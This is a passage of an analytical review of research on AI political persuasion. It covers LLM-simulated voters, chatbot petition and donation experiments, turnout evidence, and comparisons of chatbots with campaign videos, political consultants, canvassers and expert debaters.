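Simulated voters also differ too little within each party. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared three models' answers with human answers to three US surveys. Simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real ones, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model tested, gave the most extreme results. Yu and colleagues' best method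 still produced a Republican lead of 47.6 points among simulated men, when the real lead was 2. If a simulation turns most people into typical partisans, it has too few voters near the middle for a campaign to win over.

Adding randomness makes the answers more varied but also less stable. When Bang and colleagues tried this and similar remedies with one model, the consistency of answers fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level, and simulated voters who were asked again appeared to change their opinions roughly twice as much as people do. The researchers had more success with personas that differed in lasting ways, such as in their interest in politics and the issues on which they disagree with their party.

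Results also depend on the prompt and the model. For the same respondents to a 2020 election survey, three of Yu and colleagues' prompts produced Republican shares of 30%, 10% and 47%, while the true share was 41%. In the ChangeMyView test, all eight models were harder to persuade when asked to predict the poster's reaction than when asked to play the poster. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that a simulation called FlockVote reproduced the outcome of the 2024 US election but gave unstable results across three models.

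A model's training text may also include the result of the election it is used to simulate. With the simplest prompt, Yu and colleagues' simulation overstated Republican support by about 16 points in 2016, when Trump won, and understated it by 11 in 2020, when he lost. Training on the results would produce this pattern, although the pattern may have other causes. Yu and colleagues also simulated the 2024 election with models trained on text from before it, and their best method had an average error of 3.5 points.

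### Predicting votes and predicting effects

That is a good result for predicting how groups vote. *ElectionSim* (2024), which draws on a pool of a million simulated voters, also matched US presidential voting closely at the level of states and individuals. But neither result shows that a simulation can predict what a campaign would change. The following invented example shows the difference:

| | Vote share without campaign | Vote share with campaign | Effect (percentage points) |
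|---|---|---|---|
| Real voters | 48% | 50% | 2 |
| Simulation A | 47% | 53% | 6 |
| Simulation B | 60% | 62% | 2 |

Simulation A's vote shares are both within 3 points of the real ones, but its estimate of the effect is three times the real effect. Simulation B's estimate of the effect is exactly right, although both of its vote shares are off by 12 points.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found the same problem in real data. They simulated an experiment that had tested 11 messages and exercises about climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, but their errors in estimating the effects were 2.1 times as large. Choosing the prompt that best matched people's answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight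 of nine cases.

The errors were largest for behaviour. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was 0.11 among people but 0.39 in the basic simulation with GPT-4o mini. A simulated electorate could therefore hide the gap between attitudes and actions that Hackenburg and colleagues found with petitions.

Language models simulating people often get the direction of an effect right. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found this for several effects in a survey experiment, but the size of the effects varied between models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not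 been significant in people. This is a serious weakness in election research, where many real effects are close to zero.

### Validation against human data

To justify using simulated voters to estimate persuasion, researchers would need to compare simulated effects with those measured in real experiments. The comparison should include treatments that failed, and cover the same kind of voter, message and outcome as the intended use. Researchers should fix the prompts in advance and use experiments whose results the models could not have seen in training. Li and Ji recommend that, until simulations pass such tests, researchers use them only to generate hypotheses and choose which designs to try on people.

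Hullman and colleagues favour a method that keeps some human participants in every study. Researchers run the experiment on a modest random sample of people, simulate those same people, and use the difference to correct a much larger simulation:

corrected effect = simulated effect in the large sample + (human effect − simulated effect in the small sample)

If the large simulation shows an effect of 6 points, and the small sample shows 2 points for people and 5 for their simulated counterparts, the simulation overestimates the effect by 3 points and the corrected effect is 3 points. The correction removes the simulation's bias on average, but it saves money only if simulated answers correlate strongly with real ones. At the correlation of 0.31 that Proma and colleagues' best model achieved for first answers, even an unlimited number of simulated voters would reduce the number of human participants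 needed by only about 10%. Asking participants for their opinion before the conversation reduces that number by 64%, at the correlation of 0.8 assumed earlier.

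## Petitions, donations and other political actions

Political actions require participants to give something up, even if only an email address or a few pence, whereas moving a slider or naming a candidate does not. Researchers can also observe actions without relying on what participants tell them. The outcome is usually a yes or a no, so a rise in someone's support for a cause from 60 to 70 out of 100 would register on an opinion scale but may not change whether they sign a petition.

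Researchers lose some precision when they measure actions instead of attitudes. Participants can rate a policy before and after a conversation, but they can sign a petition only once, so the analysis has no baseline to adjust for. If about 40% of people sign, reliably detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two chatbots takes about 4,200 people per group, by the same statistical standards as before.

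### How to record an action

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two petition studies, one in September 2025 with 8,000 participants and one in March 2026 with 9,950. The 17,950 responses came from 14,779 UK adults, so if nobody entered the same study twice, 3,171 people took part in both and had read the first study's debriefing before they started the second study. Each study used eight real petitions, and the two studies together used ten different ones, from organisations such as the Electoral Reform Society, the Woodland Trust and Liberty.

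Each participant received one randomly assigned petition and rated their support for it and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. About a fifth of participants then had a control conversation on a subject such as recycling or antibiotics. The rest talked with a model that had hidden instructions to persuade them to sign. Conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes. Everyone then rated the petition and the organisation again and was asked whether they wanted to sign.

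Those who did could open a separate page, enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and click to sign. They could stop at any point, and only people who completed every step counted as signing. The details went to the petition website and the researchers did not store them, which protects privacy but makes it harder to check whether the addresses were genuine. Because the control group received the same request, the persuasive effect excludes the effect of the request itself.

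The first study measured three other actions. Participants could give the organisation any part of a bonus, which the software randomly set at £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. They could click the screen up to 100 times to raise 3 pence per click for the organisation. They could also redirect the money to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The second study kept only a version of this last choice, in which participants directed 25 pence to the organisation, to GiveWell or to neither.

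### Signing, giving and clicking

| Action | Study | Effect compared with control conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | First | 12.8 percentage points |
| Signed the petition | Second | 19.7 percentage points |
| Donated from the bonus | First | 4.9% of the bonus, or about 8 pence |
| Kept the money with the petition's organisation | First | 11.3 percentage points |
| Directed 25 pence to the petition's organisation | Second | 6.1 percentage points |
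| Clicked to raise money | First | 2.3 clicks |

The effects on signing are large, and dropout is unlikely to explain them. The analysis of the first study excluded 339 people who left after assignment. Even if all of them had been in the persuasive group and none would have signed, the estimated effect would fall by at most 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed other randomized experiments on petition signing, including some with face-to-face canvassing. Their own effects were similar to or larger than those in many of these experiments, although the experiments varied widely.

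The second study's new persuasion strategies explain only part of why it produced more signatures than the first. Both studies included an instruction to give facts about the issue, and the effect of that instruction rose from about 12 percentage points in the first study to 16.2 in the second. The second study used some newer models, two different petitions and a new sample, any of which could have contributed.

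The other actions had much smaller stakes. The extra clicks raised about 7 pence per person. Redirecting money to GiveWell cost participants nothing, so the 11.3-point effect is closer to a stated preference between two charities than to a sacrifice.

The clicking result is also fragile because it depends partly on one petition, Save the Children's call to stop rising child poverty, and is no longer statistically significant without it. Removing an eighth of the sample widens the margin of error by only about 7%, which would not by itself make the original result (p = 0.015) insignificant. The average effect for the other seven petitions must therefore be smaller than the average for all eight, below about 2 clicks. The study tested six outcomes, so a p-value of 0.015 for one of them was only modest evidence even with all eight petitions included.

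### Whether effects on attitudes predict effects on actions

Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the types of conversation that most increased support also produced the most signatures. Because this finding compares types of conversation rather than people, supporters of a cause may still be much more likely to sign than opponents. The average persuasive conversation increased both support and signing.

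The correlation of 0.05 above, across the first study's 15 combinations of model and instructions, has an approximate 95% interval of −0.47 to 0.55. Across the second study's eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79). Pooling the two studies gives 0.09 (−0.37 to 0.51). The researchers correctly report no significant relationship, but a moderate one could easily exist.

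The relationship between the true effects could be stronger still, because noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Each combination in the first study had about 430 participants, so chance alone would give its signing rate a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Suppose that the true effects on signing vary between combinations with a standard deviation of 2 points. Only about 40% of the variation in the estimates would then reflect real differences. If the share were 80% for the effects on support, the two would combine as follows:

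expected correlation = true correlation × √(0.4 × 0.8) = true correlation × 0.57

A true correlation of 0.8 would typically appear as about 0.45, which is inside the interval for the first study. The observed correlation would be even lower if the effects varied less between combinations. If all 15 combinations increased signing equally, there would be no differences for the effects on support to predict. Using the same participants for both estimates can instead inflate the correlation, because a combination that happens to get easily persuaded people may look effective on both measures.

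Noise was less of a problem in the second study. The test for whether the strategies differed in their effect on signing gave a chi-squared statistic of 22.42 (p = 0.002), which would average 7 if all eight strategies worked equally well. Roughly two-thirds of the variation in the signing estimates therefore reflected real differences between strategies. The effects on support also varied widely, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. The main weakness is that eight strategies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

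The review of 317 studies discussed earlier found that messages performed similarly on attitudes and behaviour, which also gives some reason to expect a positive relationship. Two imprecise correlations near zero are not enough to show that chatbots are an exception.

### Learning and facts

Participants' own reports of learning provide better evidence. After the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they had learned something new. The average rating correlated strongly with the effect on petition support (0.87 in the first study and 0.85 in the second), but weakly and negatively with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

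A correlation of 0.87 would be very unlikely if the estimated effects on support were mostly noise. The estimates for signing are noisier, but noise probably can't explain the whole difference. If learning were as closely related to signing as to support, the first study should have found a correlation of about 0.6, even with the noise assumed above. The correlation it found has an approximate interval of −0.61 to 0.39, which excludes 0.6. This suggests that the effects on support and signing have at least partly different causes. Learning may not be the cause of the change in attitudes, though, since people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say that they learned something.

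Comparing the instructions avoids this problem because the researchers assigned them at random. In the first study, telling models to provide facts about the issue increased support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for persuasion prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. The effects on signing were almost equal, at about 12 and 13 percentage points.

In the second study, the fact-based strategy was again among the best at increasing support, but it had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 percentage points compared with an average of about 20 for the other seven strategies. With about 1,000 people in the fact-based group and 7,000 in the others combined, the margin of error for this gap is about 3.3 points, so the difference is probably real. This comparison is much more informative than a correlation across eight strategies because it uses individual people's answers.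 The researchers also preregistered their analysis of information in this study, whereas the corresponding analysis in the first study was exploratory. A campaign that chose its instructions by their effect on attitudes could have ended up with fewer signatures.

The most effective strategy let the model combine any of the others, and it increased signing by 23.7 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments by 20.6. The order of these three is uncertain because the study, with about 1,000 people per strategy, could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more between any two. According to the abstract, all eight strategies outperformed the most effective strategy for attitudes, but at most seven could have, since that strategy was one of the eight.

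Facts may still be useful for prompting action, despite these results. Another of the eight strategies used facts about what an individual's action would achieve. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested this strategy in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI using it raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

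### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

As described above, attitudes moved mainly among non-supporters, and signing rose mainly among supporters. This helps explain how a conversation could be better at changing attitudes but worse at producing signatures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues counted participants as supporters only if they scored a petition above 5 on the seven-point scale, so the non-supporters included people who mildly supported it.

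Suppose that half of a sample already supports a petition. One chatbot raises support among the other half by 10 points on a 100-point scale and signing among supporters by 20 percentage points. A second chatbot raises support by 4 points and signing by 28 percentage points in the same groups. If supporters' ratings do not change and nobody else signs, the first chatbot has the larger average effect on support (5 points versus 2), but the second has the larger average effect on signing (14 percentage points versus 10).

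The limits of the measures could produce part of this split. Supporters have little room to move up the scale, while a firm opponent can become much less hostile and still not want to sign. The researchers' robustness check indicated that ceiling effects did not account for the pattern, but the analysis was exploratory, so a preregistered replication would be valuable.

The size of the average effects also suggests that changed attitudes do not explain most of the signatures. In the second study, the conversations increased petition support by only 0.15 standard deviations. If signing rose from 40% to about 60%, that would equal a shift of about half a standard deviation in underlying willingness to sign. People who already support a petition may sign it without changing their opinion, once someone raises the subject and asks them to act.

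### Petitions for invented organisations

A study can also measure actions without involving a real campaign. For their public policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues invented local civic non-profits and told participants that the research team was working with them. The study did not allow participants to leave the browser window, so they couldn't look the organisations up. Participants could express interest in signing a petition anonymously and could give up part or all of a bonus, worth £3 in the UK. An anonymous signature requires less commitment than one with a name and email address, but giving up the bonus was a real sacrifice for anyone who believed the story.

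Both versions of the chatbot increased petition signing compared with the one-sided cards, but donations did not differ significantly between the groups. In the finance experiments, the chatbots increased the number of people who invested a bonus in their chosen strategy, but not the number who asked to see a financial adviser. In the health experiments, the groups did not differ significantly on either action. A result for one action therefore does not reliably predict the result for another, even when the same people make both decisions after the same conversation.

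The petition measure also mixes changing people's minds with moving them to act. Participants saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures only for the side the chatbot or the cards had supported. Suppose 50% of people end up on the supported side after talking with the chatbot and 40% after reading the cards, and half of each group signs whatever petition it sees. The researchers would then count signatures from 25% of the chatbot group and 20% of the card group, although the chatbot made nobody more willing to sign petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by giving each participant one fixed petition, whatever their opinion.

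### From a signature to a vote

Signing a petition during a paid survey is a real political action, but it is probably easier to influence than a vote. Participants sign a few minutes after hearing one side, while being paid for their time. Voters usually act days or weeks after a conversation, in their own time, and may hear from the other side in between. They also choose between rival candidates or parties, while petition signers decide only whether to support a single cause. Since the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, the result is better evidence of the potential to increase turnout than of the potential to change how people vote.

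Field experiments have found much smaller effects on turnout. The closest example involves a chatbot that predates modern language models. In *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, Mann (2020) studied reminders sent to users of Resistbot, a service that turned their texts into faxes to Congress, before a 2019 election. The reminders, which included polling places and opening hours, raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. Mann also reports that Resistbot's own experiments in 2018 found smaller increases. Resistbot's users had already chosen a political service, so the same message might have affected other voters differently.

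One-way messages provide another comparison. In *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?*, Hirvonen, Lassander and colleagues (2024) tested text message reminders on young Finns, and turnout rose by about 0.9 percentage points. Kling and Stratmann found that a partisan campaign's automated phone calls in the 2014 US midterm elections added three votes for every thousand people called.

These figures are not directly comparable with 12.8 or 19.7 percentage points, because the petition studies used forced exposure, while a campaign's average includes people who ignored the message. If one in ten people contacted by a campaign had a conversation that raised their chance of voting by 13 percentage points, turnout among everyone contacted would rise by 1.3 points. The gap between the effects on petition signing and turnout could therefore come from lower exposure, the greater difficulty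 of getting people to vote, or both.

No experiment yet seems to have measured whether language models affect turnout records, voter registration or messages to representatives. Ash, Galletta and Opocher measured self-reported voting in a study of BallotBot, a chatbot that answered questions about California's ballot initiatives in November 2024. They surveyed voters three times around election day and found no clear effect on whether or how people said they had voted. BallotBot was meant to inform rather than persuade, and the comparison group used an ordinary digital voter guide, so the result does not show what effect a persuasive chatbot would have compared with no contact. In Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, an AI voter guide increased people's stated intention to vote, which is not an observed action.

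Campaigns may now be able to provide the missing evidence. A growing number of them used language models to hold text conversations with voters before the 2026 US midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day. A campaign could randomly leave some voters off its list and compare turnout in the two groups using public records. If 70% of the voters left off the list turned out, detecting a 2-point increase would take about 8,200 people per group, as in the earlier turnout example. But if only one in ten voters replied and only they were affected, a 2-point increase among them would be 0.2 points across the whole group, and the campaign would need about a hundred times as many people.

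## Comparison with human persuaders

A chatbot that changes opinions or collects signatures gives a campaign something new only if people could not do this equally well. Researchers have compared models with human persuaders in four ways. The weakest comparison uses an effect from an earlier study of canvassing or advertising. A better one tests texts written by people and texts written by a model in the same experiment. Other experiments show some participants a real campaign advertisement while others talk with a chatbot. The strongest design has a live person chat with participants in place of the model, so that the participants, issues and questions are the same and only the persuader differs.

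### Effects borrowed from earlier studies

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, on whether US campaigns changed people's choice of candidate. The campaigns used mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising. The average effect depended on the type of election and the timing:

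| Setting | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months, all contact, earlier studies | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, last two months, canvassing and calls, with the new studies | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
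| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaign contact shortly before a general election persuades about one voter in 800. By then voters know each candidate's party and have heard both sides, so one more message changes little. The average effect is clearly positive for ballot measures, which carry no party label. Kalla and Broockman also describe the effect in primaries as significant, but its confidence interval includes zero.

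The 10-point gaps that Lin and colleagues found between opposing chatbots in Canada and Poland are much larger than these figures. Low exposure, as when people throw leaflets away, can't explain why canvassing had almost no effect. In Kalla and Broockman's own randomized experiments, canvassers gave either a political message or a placebo message to people who had answered the door, and the analysis compared only those people.

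Comparisons between chatbots and human persuaders depend on when researchers measure the effect. In Ohio, canvassing in late August and early September 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 6 percentage points, when measured immediately. By election day the effect was zero. Most chatbot studies take their main measurement within minutes, so the immediate canvassing effect is the fairer comparison for them.

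Effects also depend on the outcome measured. In a door-to-door experiment, *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), the same two researchers found lasting change in attitudes towards transgender people. Party loyalty makes people's choice of candidate harder to change than most of their attitudes, so a chatbot's effect on a policy question should not be compared with a canvasser's effect on a vote.

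Advertising experiments resemble the chatbot studies more closely. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context, Message*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. Effects were small regardless of who sent the message or who saw it. Hewitt et al. (2024) analysed tests that campaigns had run on their own advertisements, including some for every US Senate race rated a toss-up before the 2020 and 2022 elections. A large archive like this is a more reliable benchmark than one advertisement, which might be unusually effective or ineffective.

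Even for advertisements, survey results may not carry over to elections. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment with online advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and estimated their effect on the Democratic vote share in each precinct. The effect was small, and the estimate was fairly precise.

Lin and colleagues compared their chatbots with advertisements from earlier experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* objects that the participants and settings differed. The comparison is useful as a rough check, but it can't show that a chatbot would be a few points more persuasive than an advertisement.

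### Messages written by political consultants

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked eight US political consultants to write messages of under 200 words. The consultants wrote 18 messages, three on each side of three issues. GPT-4 wrote messages of about the same average length, 187 words. The 4,955 American participants either read one message on each issue or, in the control group, read none.

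The study also tested whether GPT-4 did better when it imitated a Democrat or a Republican, which made no significant difference overall. Without the imitation, GPT-4 compared with the consultants as follows:

| Position argued | GPT-4's lead (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | 4.1 |
| Deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration | 3.4 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response to pandemics | 6.3 |
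| US elections are not rigged | 0.9 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.5 |

GPT-4 led the consultants by an average of 4.6 points on the three right-leaning positions and 0.8 points on the three left-leaning ones. All eight consultants were Democrats. They wrote roughly as much for the right-leaning positions as for the others, so they probably did not neglect them, but people may argue less well against their own beliefs. The left-leaning positions are therefore the more informative comparison, and on those GPT-4 roughly equalled the consultants.

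The consultants were also working in an unfamiliar way, since they normally write slogans or speeches, often in teams and over weeks. With thousands of readers, the estimates for these 18 messages are fairly precise, but they can't show how well messages by other consultants would have done.

### Chatbots and campaign videos

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues assigned 5,198 Americans to an unrelated video, a persuasive video or a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tried to make both persuasive treatments strong. They chose a three-minute video, in which a teacher describes undocumented students who could not afford college, because it had worked well in earlier research. They used training materials for canvassers to write the chatbot's instructions, which were to listen, show compassion and build rapport.

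The chatbot moved opinion by 0.363 points on the five-point scale and the video by 0.349 (p = 0.601). The p-value implies a 95% interval for the difference, rescaled to 100 points, from about 1 point in the video's favour to 1.7 in the chatbot's. The study was therefore large enough to show that the two effects were close, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference.

Chen and colleagues also had the chatbot introduce itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI. The immediate effects were the same to two decimal places, though a difference of up to 1.6 points out of 100 in either direction remains possible. Their second experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and replaced the long video with real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The advertisements were as persuasive as the chatbot or slightly more so, depending on the measure.

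*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports the opposite result. Its first study, in August 2025, compared four newer models with a video of 30 to 60 seconds that argued for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The models raised the share of supporters by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. The paper gives these effects as 0.203 and 0.135 "scale points", but they are proportions of people. The effect was 22.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 20.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19.0 for GPT-4.1 and 18.8 for Grok 4.

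The study was also meant to include a video against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page. The researchers moved these people into the control group and took an estimate of human persuasion from the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, where an advertisement had reduced support by 9.7 percentage points. They then gave more weight to participants in that experiment who resembled the new sample on ten characteristics, which lowered the estimate to 5.9 points. The average effect for the models was 13.6 points.

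That adjustment calls for caution because it cut the estimate by almost 40%, even though the two samples differed only slightly on the ten characteristics. It also halved the standard error, from 1.6 to 0.8 points, although unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise. Without the adjustment, the models' lead falls from 7.7 to 3.9 points, with an approximate interval of 0.5 to 7.3. The models probably still did better, but the size of their lead is much less certain.

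### Why the result reversed

The newer models could be more persuasive, but the design also changed. The earlier chatbots followed canvassing-style instructions and typically wrote 258 to 281 words per conversation. In the benchmark's first study, the models were told either simply to persuade or to use facts, and they typically wrote 614 words. Hackenburg and colleagues found that canvassing-style instructions made models less persuasive than a basic instruction did, so the new instructions alone could have made the newer chatbots more persuasive.

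The chatbots' effects, however, hardly changed:

| Share who agreed with the persuader | Chatbot, second experiment by Chen and colleagues | Average of four models, benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition (percentage points) | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Minimum wage (percentage points) | 12.5 | 13.6 |

The human persuaders' results changed more than the chatbot's. In the earlier experiment, the effects of the tuition advertisement and the chatbot were within 0.033 scale points of each other, but in the benchmark the video's effect was almost 7 percentage points smaller than the chatbot's. A different video, a different sample or chance could have reduced the video's effect. On the minimum wage, the chatbot had already outperformed the advertisement by 2.8 points on this measure in the earlier experiment.

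The results for Claude models alone give some support to the idea that models improved. The effect on support for in-state tuition was 15.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (reported in the appendix), 20.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. But each figure comes from a different sample, and the instructions and length also changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. There is good evidence that newer models beat this particular video, but only weak evidence that they did so because they had become more persuasive. A clearer test would give old and new models the same instructions and length limit, and compare both with several advertisements.

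### Model rankings and the instruction to use facts

The benchmark's second study, in November 2025, had no human comparison. Its 6,157 participants talked with newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with Grok 4 again, or were in the control group. In both studies, Claude had the largest effect overall and Grok the smallest. The order depends on the instructions, though:

| Model | Plain instruction (percentage points) | Instruction to use facts (percentage points) |
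|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4, first study | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4, second study | 10.4 | 13.7 |

In the second study, GPT-5 had the largest effect of any model with the plain instruction and the smallest with the instruction to use facts. A company that tested only one instruction could therefore conclude that GPT-5 was either the most or the least persuasive model, depending on which instruction it used. The evidence is strongest for the losses in the two GPT models. GPT-4.1's loss of 4.4 points is about 2.7 times its approximate standard error, while the gains for Claude and Grok in the first study were under one point and could easily be due to chance.

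The researchers suggest that their choice of models explains why they did not find the overall advantage Hackenburg and colleagues found for the same instruction. This is plausible, since the earlier research did not include these models. A contest between humans and AI therefore tests a particular combination of model and instruction.

### Debates with other participants

People can't get replies to their objections from a video or written message, so Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had Americans debate either GPT-4 or another participant. Each of the 900 participants argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, in three timed stages totalling ten minutes. Some opponents, human or AI, received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political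 affiliation.

Without this information, GPT-4 and human opponents did not differ significantly. With it, GPT-4 raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2% compared with a human who lacked it (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Salvi and colleagues also express this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, a figure that follows from the odds ratio:

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

This percentage leaves out ties. If 40 of every 100 comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would win about 39 and lose 21.

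The text limits put the model at a disadvantage, because its instructions allowed only one or two sentences per stage, while humans wrote more. But its human opponents were ordinary participants who had three or four minutes to write each contribution and often defended a view they did not hold. Among opponents who agreed with their assigned side, GPT-4 with personal information still had an advantage, although the smaller sample made the estimate very imprecise.

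Arguing a side also affects the person whose opinion the study measures. In every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal information, participants tended to move towards the side they had argued. GPT-4 may therefore have done better than human opponents partly because it hardened people's views less. The experiment had no control group without a debate, so it can't separate this effect from persuasion.

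The large benefit of personal information is also hard to reconcile with later, much larger studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found an average gain of 0.43 percentage points. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal information outperformed human opponents without it by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to 9 points on a 100-point scale. The study included only 150 debates against GPT-4 in each information condition, so it may have overestimated the benefit, though the debate format could also make personal details more useful.

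### An average over unlike studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of their answers. The average was 0.02 in favour of the models (interval −0.048 to 0.093). If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30, this average difference is about half a point.

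This average doesn't show that AI and humans are equally persuasive in general. The outcomes include attitude change, intentions, people's choice of quiz answers and, in two comparisons, ratings of how effective a vaccine message seemed. The human comparisons range from written messages to live opponents. About 76% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average hides cases where one side did better.

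The pooled result also draws heavily on the studies already described. The two experiments by Chen and colleagues supplied 48% of the participants, and Salvi and colleagues supplied two more comparisons. The search ended in May 2025, before the benchmark and any live conversational contest between models and trained human persuaders.

The meta-analysis also examined whether model, topic and format explained the variation. The analysis that included all three factors estimated five differences from 12 results, which is too little data. It implied, for instance, that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models when the other factors were held constant.

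### Live contests with experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues asked whether skilled and well-paid people could do better. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. In the first three, software assigned each persuadee to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation. The persuader argued for one of ten UK policy stances, and persuadees rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

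The researchers recruited several kinds of human persuader:

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour; about £8 more per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
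| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; about £8.50 more per conversation; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 an hour; about £10 more per conversation; 8 further hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All except the ordinary survey workers also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The bonus per conversation was £15 times the ratio of the person's persuasive effect to the AI's, so someone half as persuasive as the AI earned £7.50.

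The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 survey workers who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which policies the contest would use. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

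AI was more persuasive than every human group, and it led on all ten issues. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the human groups. Dropout differed between conditions in the first two experiments, but AI remained more persuasive after a correction for this.

The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average of 13.9 percentage points, and the highest was 9.9. But the method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, because a few conversations provide little evidence about one person. Coached debaters held only about 25 conversations each. If answers have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjustment, as in the earlier conversation studies, each debater's result has a standard error of 3 points from chance. The data show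 that experts as persuasive as the AI must be rare, but there were too few conversations per person to identify one reliably.

The coaching used the AI that had beaten the debaters. The debaters could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage point, which was not statistically significant (interval −0.5 to 2.5).

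AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards. The 6.0 figure compares the debaters only with AI conversations in the same experiment, while the 4.6 in the table uses an average across three experiments. Since the debaters improved by about 1 point, roughly half of the 1.9-point reduction came from AI doing slightly worse in the second experiment.

### AI at human length and speed

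Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write messages of human length and wait as long as a human would before replying.

Models did not reliably obey instructions about length, so the researchers changed the target each day:

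new target = (desired average − share completed × average so far) ÷ (1 − share completed)

If 40% of the conversations are complete, with messages averaging 60 words, and the desired average is 51, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. Long messages early in the study therefore led to shorter ones later.

The restrictions removed AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters. The difference between restricted AI and the debaters was 0.0 percentage points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than restricted AI.

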